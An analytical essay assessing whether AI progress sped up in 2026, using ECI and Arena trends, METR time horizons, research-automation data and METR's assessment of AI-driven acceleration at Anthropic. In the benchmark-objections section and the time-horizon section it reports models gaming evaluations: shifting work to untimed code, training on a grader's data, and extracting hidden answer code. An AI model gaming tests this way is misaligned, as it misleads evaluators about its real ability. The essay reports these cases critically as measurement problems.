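| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The largest ratio is the least informative because it depends on a single step, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, over about two months. A slope ratio calculated right after a jump can't distinguish a one-time gain from a lasting increase in pace. In a hypothetical example, a company releases a model every two months and its models improve by one point a month, until one release brings an extra 6 points. If the break is placed at the model before that release, the new slope is 8 points in two months, which is 4 times the old slope. If the company then returns to its old pace, the ratio falls to 2.5 after the next release, to 2 six months after the break and to 1.5 after a year. If the pace had doubled instead, the ratio would stay at 2.

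Anthropic's later figures, quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay about Mythos Preview, put the model 5.8 points above a trend line that rises by 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of schedule. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd read Anthropic's chart as showing about six months of progress in two, and considered several explanations.

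Chance is one possible explanation. A single model has little effect on the best estimate of a trend, and Anthropic's error bars were large. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could measure its ability precisely.

Anthropic may also have been catching up, since its models had been behind the industry's best on ECI. A company can close a gap quickly without advancing the frontier much. An outside estimate that converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale put Mythos Preview at about 161, close to the trend for all companies. Todd thinks even that estimate is slightly too high.

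A third possibility is an unusually large increase in computing power. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times larger. Companies can't repeat such increases every few months, so a jump caused by one would bring future progress forward without raising the long-term rate.

The explanation that matters most for takeoff is a feedback loop in which AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to make progress three times as fast. Todd considers this unlikely. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but it could not have helped to build itself, and the models that could have helped were weaker. Todd cites an estimate that the true productivity gain was 1.6 times, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also depends on computing power.

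Anthropic came to the same conclusion. It interviewed the researchers behind the advances it could identify and found that AI had not helped them significantly. It also followed up early claims that the model had made major discoveries by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than, or different from, what people first thought. This is reasonable evidence, but outsiders can't check most of it because Anthropic kept the details of the research secret.

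Todd also mentions that models may be learning general skills for long tasks, such as planning and correcting their own mistakes. Progress on such tasks could then keep accelerating even without a feedback loop. Todd finds chance, catching up and extra computing power more plausible, but doesn't rule out any of the explanations.

### What later models showed

Later models should return to the old slope if a jump came from a lucky result or a one-off increase in computing power, but should pull further and further ahead of the old trend line if it came from a feedback loop.

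The first evidence came within weeks, when Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only 1.0 point above the company's old trend line, within the error bars. But this was not a fair test, because the model was less capable than Mythos Preview and so did not advance Anthropic's frontier.

A comparison with the whole industry is more useful. The table compares ECI scores with Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, fitted to records up to June 2026.

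| Model | Released | ECI | Trend line at the time | Approximate difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 154.3 | -4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 157.1 | -2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 161 | 159.5 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | about 165.5 | +0.5 |

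Anthropic had been behind the trend and closing the gap before Mythos Preview, which supports the catching-up explanation. Mythos Preview scored roughly 6 points higher than Opus 4.6. About 2 of those points reflect two months of ordinary industry progress, and another 2 made up Anthropic's deficit relative to the trend. OpenAI reached a similar score the same month.

The score for GPT-6 Astra comes from *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee). This score is the best test in the table because Epoch AI had fitted the line before the model came out. From Mythos Preview to GPT-6 Astra, the frontier rose about 5 points in five months, or 12 points a year. If progress had tripled in April, the frontier would have been close to 180 by September, and even at double the usual pace it would have been above 170.

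These figures are strong evidence against a lasting acceleration in the spring of 2026, at least on Epoch AI's index. Todd gives more weight to Anthropic's version of the index, which probably includes more programming and long tasks, because skill at those tasks matters more for a feedback loop. Mythos Preview could have improved more on those tasks than it did overall.

Announcing a slowdown in August would have been as wrong as announcing a takeoff in April. No model beat Fable 5 during the summer, and by the start of September the record was almost 3 points below the trend line, but GPT-6 Astra then made up the difference in one release.

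By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led ECI. A company can make a large jump on an index without raising the top score, as OpenAI did on a rival index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra and overtook Google's best model. Fable 5.2, which had come out a week earlier, was still ahead.

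### Objections to the benchmark evidence

The error margins on ECI are wide compared with the steps between models. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval is 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and 156.1 to 161.2 for GPT-5.4 Pro, which set a record three months earlier, so the two overlap. This uncertainty seriously weakens conclusions drawn from a single step, but it is less of a problem for a trend across a dozen models, because random errors partly cancel out.

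Errors that affect all the newest models won't cancel out. The newest models have the fewest benchmarks hard enough to measure them, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests. The scale is therefore least reliable at the top, where a new acceleration would first appear.

Another objection is that the evidence comes mostly from mathematics and programming, the subjects best suited to reasoning training. Epoch AI itself warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. This limits what the 2024 acceleration can show about takeoff in Davidson's sense, which requires AI that can do all cognitive tasks.

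Even mathematics and software engineering have not improved equally. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates a separate score for each, keeping the difficulty of each benchmark fixed and re-estimating only the models' abilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. These scales also fix Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so GPT-6 Astra was as far ahead of GPT-5 in mathematics as GPT-5 was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each advance took a little over a year, so progress in mathematics had kept its pace but had not accelerated again.

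Companies can also train for benchmarks, and if they do so more each year, ECI will rise faster than general ability. Models can also cheat during a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview had to make a program run faster, and it moved the work to a part that was not timed. In another, it found the data that the grader used and trained a forecasting model on it. Anthropic caught both tricks and threw out the results, but other testers may not always do so.

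One way to check benchmark scores is to give models real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, so high benchmark scores evidently don't guarantee good work. But this result only shows the models' level of ability, and they could fall short of the standard even while their progress was accelerating. Testing for acceleration would require repeating the same tasks with several generations of models.

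### The same test for Arena

According to Stanford HAI's figures, Arena's top rating rose about 4 points a month before February 2025 and 7.5 a month from then to March 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro added 40 of the later points in a single jump in March 2025. The other 58 work out to about 5 a month, only slightly faster than before, and the rise since March 2026 has been slower. These numbers fit a single jump followed by growth at roughly the old rate better than they fit a lasting acceleration.

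Stanford HAI's three ratings and Arena's rating for November 2026 are too few for a proper test of acceleration. A line with one bend has four adjustable numbers: its starting height, its two slopes and the date of the bend. Fitting them would use all four data points, leaving none to check the line against. By comparison, Epoch AI's first estimate used 17 frontier models.

A better test would first refit all of Arena's votes on one scale, with the same style control and a fixed mix of subjects. It would rate each model only on votes cast after its release, so that luck in private testing doesn't count. Forecasters could then fit straight and bent lines to the records up to a given date and compare the lines' predictions for the next six months. They should repeat this with the records joined by straight lines, with each company's main releases instead of the records, and with individual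 models left out.

Anyone testing for acceleration should also measure how often the test gives a false alarm, as Ho and colleagues did. They could simulate thousands of histories with steady progress, using Arena's real release dates and error margins, and count how often the test reports an acceleration. If it does so in a third of them, an acceleration reported in the real data is weak evidence that progress sped up.

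Forecasters would have to wait longer to detect a smaller acceleration. If the top rating had been rising by 5 points a month and the pace doubled, it would be 30 points above the old trend after six months, which is well outside the usual error margins. If the pace rose by only a fifth, the difference after six months would be 6 points, which is within the 10-point margin that a newly released model can have.

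## Task length and research automation: measures closer to takeoff

A rise in the pace of AI progress can make takeoff start sooner without making it shorter. Suppose that, at today's pace, AI will be able to do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks in four years and all of them four years after that. If extra spending doubles the pace for only two years, takeoff in Davidson's sense starts in two years but still lasts four. If the pace doubles because AI is helping to improve AI, and that help continues, takeoff starts in two years and lasts two, or less if the help grows.

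Arena's ratings look the same in both cases until the extra spending runs out. Measures of how long a task AI can complete, and of how much of AI research it can do, are closer to the cause.

### How the feedback loop works

AI companies make better models by using more computing power and by finding better software, meaning more efficient algorithms and training methods. If AI does the research, better software can speed up the search for further improvements. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But improvements also tend to get harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first.

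In a hypothetical example, the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and every later doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. The AI workforce doubles with each doubling of efficiency, so the second takes 9 months (12 × 1.5/2) and the third a little under 7. If each doubling needed three times as much research as the one before, the second would take 18 months and the third 27, so progress would slow.

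This assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, and the larger workforce would have to share the same chips. If doubling the workforce multiplies its output by only 1.4, the second doubling in the first version takes nearly 13 months instead of 9, and the third takes longer still.

Much of the disagreement about takeoff speed comes down to these two numbers, and nobody knows either well. In a post for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. Davidson, whose 2023 model has a fairly strong loop, later studied how far the loop could go on software improvements alone if the chip supply stayed fixed.

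### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's time horizon measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, and METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each length, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One way to write the curve is

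p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve gives 80 percent.

The two horizons can be far apart. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, but according to Todd it was 80 percent reliable only on tasks of about one hour. A curve through those two points has a b of 0.56. On that curve, the model has a 68 percent chance of completing a three-hour task and a 32 percent chance of completing a 48-hour one.

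The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The figure does not mean that AI can do half of all 12-hour jobs. METR's contractors know nothing about the project when they start, so their times are closer to a new employee's than an experienced colleague's. The tasks also have clear goals that a program can check, and agents do worse when the work is messier.

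Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that it now doubles every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. These doubling times imply that yearly growth has risen from about 3.3-fold to about tenfold.

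That is a real acceleration, and Epoch AI's comparison of curves links it to reasoning models. But even a short doubling time is steady progress on a logarithmic scale if it stays constant. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4 months for the earlier version of METR's chart. The change from 4 to 3.6 months is too small to be good evidence of a second acceleration.

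### When the tasks run out

Time horizons have risen faster than some experts expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, she had called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has a time horizon of about 40 hours.

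However, the longest horizons are the least certain. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans about 13 months of progress at the current rate. The longest task in the set at that time took 30 hours, according to Todd. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Long tasks are also expensive to time. METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. If those estimates are too long, the best models' horizons will be overestimated. The trend also depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes.

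Cheating is another problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depends heavily on how many cheating runs METR catches and whether it counts them as failures.

METR's update of 20 November added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one new task, models had to design evaluations that METR could use to test AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

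Real work may be harder still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, METR's trend implies horizons for comparable models that are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

If real work follows the same trend but later, a factor of 33 means a delay of about 18 months. That would postpone a takeoff without making it less likely in the end. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, so the delay may be getting longer. Four months is a short period, though, and Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from models' ECI scores, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

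### How much of the research can AI do?

AI companies can also measure research automation directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at tasks that the company's researchers gave to AI agents and that would take a person two to four hours. In October, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of these without help, up from 23 percent in March.

AI agents' success varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for users.

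The overall figure can therefore change because researchers hand over different work. If half the tasks were monitoring and half were inference code, agents would complete 52 percent. If monitoring grew to 70 percent of the tasks, they would complete 63 percent without being any better. The figure can also understate improvement, because people who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks. OpenAI sells these agents and chooses what to publish about them, so an outside check would be valuable.

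Research also requires good judgment about which experiments to run. The training behind reasoning models works best where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America points out that this training is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

Judgment matters for the feedback loop because a large AI workforce could run short of computing power for experiments. Judgment that halves the number of experiments a researcher needs has the same benefit as doubling the number of chips.

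*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about two case studies, points out that most tests of AI research cover narrow tasks with easily checked results. AI could therefore keep improving on those tests while people still had to choose what to study.

One remedy is to track automation across the whole job. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks involved in running a frontier AI company and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The ratings are judgments, but repeating them every few months would show whether automation was spreading to new kinds of work or only improving where it was already strong.

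### From productivity to pace

In spring 2026, Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated a 1.6-fold gain in researchers' productivity. Todd estimates that a gain of this size makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a simple way to do this calculation. Some progress comes from using more computing power to train models, and making researchers more productive doesn't speed up that part. The rest comes from software, which requires both researchers and experiments. If the two are equally important and the computing power for experiments stays the same, software progress speeds up only by the square root of the gain in productivity. When software normally accounts for a share f of progress, and researchers become L times as productive, the overall pace is multiplied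 by

(1 - f) + f × √L

| Gain in researchers' productivity | Speed of software progress | Overall pace if software is half of progress | Overall pace if software is two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times | 2.3 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |

Todd's figure matches the last column. Anthropic similarly estimated that even a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace.

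Cotra concluded that researchers would have to be 4 to 9 times as productive to double the pace of progress. Sustaining that pace requires an even larger gain, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra guesses that the necessary gain is now about 10 times, and notes that Anthropic's staff report a gain of about 12 times.

But staff estimates are poor evidence. METR (2026), reviewing an Anthropic risk report from February, criticized a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. In an earlier METR study that Todd cites, software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them. Anthropic's staff put the gain from Mythos Preview at 4 times, while Greenblatt put it at 1.6. If the figure of 12 is too high by the same ratio, the true gain is about 4.8, and the overall pace is 1.6 to 1.8 times the old one.

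OpenAI's data suggest a smaller gain. If agents took over 46 percent of all research work and needed no human time, people would still have to do the other 54 percent. They could then get through the same work at most 1.85 times as fast (1/0.54). By Cotra's formula, that speedup would raise the overall pace by about a fifth.

This limit applies only if researchers keep doing the same mix of work. Todd makes a similar argument but allows an exception if researchers switch to projects that need enormous amounts of basic engineering. A team that never had time to write a thousand small test programs might now have agents write them overnight. That could raise the team's productivity much more than one would estimate by counting its old tasks, but nobody has shown that the increase would be tenfold.

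### Twice as fast at one company

The most direct evidence of a feedback loop comes from Anthropic. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in about as much work as two and a half full-time people. They interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

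METR's central measurement, which used Anthropic's version of ECI, found that the slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors had probably been more important in late 2025.

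Outsiders can't check the most important part of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from competitors. METR took no payment and was free to state its main conclusions, so the assessment deserves more weight than a company's description of itself. But the public evidence alone supports a weaker claim than the assessment makes.

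When METR included models from every developer, the speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Anthropic catching up with the rest of the industry probably explains part of the difference, as it did with Mythos Preview. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's best score rose by 12.5 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, while the industry's trend line rose by 7.7.

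Time horizons also suggest a smaller change across the industry. Opus 4.5 could do tasks of about five hours in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra could do tasks of a working week in September 2026. The horizon therefore doubled three times in a little over nine months, or about every three months, compared with every four months before. If the pace had doubled, the best horizon would have passed 100 hours by September. The measurements are too rough to be conclusive, but they fit a speedup of 1.4 better than one of 2.

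Even a modest speedup could matter a great deal if it grows. In the AI Futures Model, a simulation from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, takeoff begins about two years after AI raises the pace of progress to 1.2 times, according to Todd. That figure uses the median assumptions of the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, and it changes with the assumptions. Cotra argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the finding several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.)

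These forecasts assume that each gain in speed helps produce the next one. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A constant twofold speedup would halve the length of takeoff in the simple example that opened this section. Takeoff would be faster than that only if AI's contribution grew more quickly than new ideas became harder to find, and one year of data from one company is too little to establish that it will.

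### Models that nobody can vote on

A takeoff driven by AI research would begin with models that companies use internally. Arena publishes no scores for unreleased models, and companies may never submit their most powerful ones. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers could therefore speed up its research for months while the leaderboard stayed flat.

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's public models could fit a single jump with Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate, but that this explanation fails when the chart includes the company's internal models. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. That change is well within METR's margin of error, but the added points came after the jump, where a lasting change in slope would show.

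Outside testers sometimes get access to a model before release. METR (2026) had ten business days with Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. It also asked whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Such testing can provide warning of a takeoff before the public has voted on the model, but it depends on the company's cooperation, and Anthropic could edit the published summary.

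The delay before outsiders learn of a change differs greatly between measures.

| Measure | Who produces it | Example of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Arena rating | Arena | Days after release, with no public scores before it |
| Time horizon | METR | About a month for Mythos Preview; no figure by September for GPT-5.5, released in April |
| Success on research tasks | OpenAI | October's results came out on 18 November |
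| Speed of progress at Anthropic | METR | A change that began around October 2025 became public in November 2026 |

The price of computing power could give an earlier but less specific signal. If AI workers became much more valuable, companies would bid more for the chips that run them. Todd notes that this price normally falls by about 30 percent a year but rose by 30 percent in four months in early 2026. Anyone can track it without a company's permission. But ordinary customers' demand for coding agents would also raise it, so a rise doesn't show that AI is speeding up AI research.

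Suppose a company releases each model four months after its researchers start using it, and its pace of progress then doubles. The leaderboard won't reflect the change for four months. If forecasters need another six months of releases to be sure that the trend has changed, they will recognize the acceleration ten months after it began. By then, the company will have made as much progress as it would have made in twenty months at its old pace.
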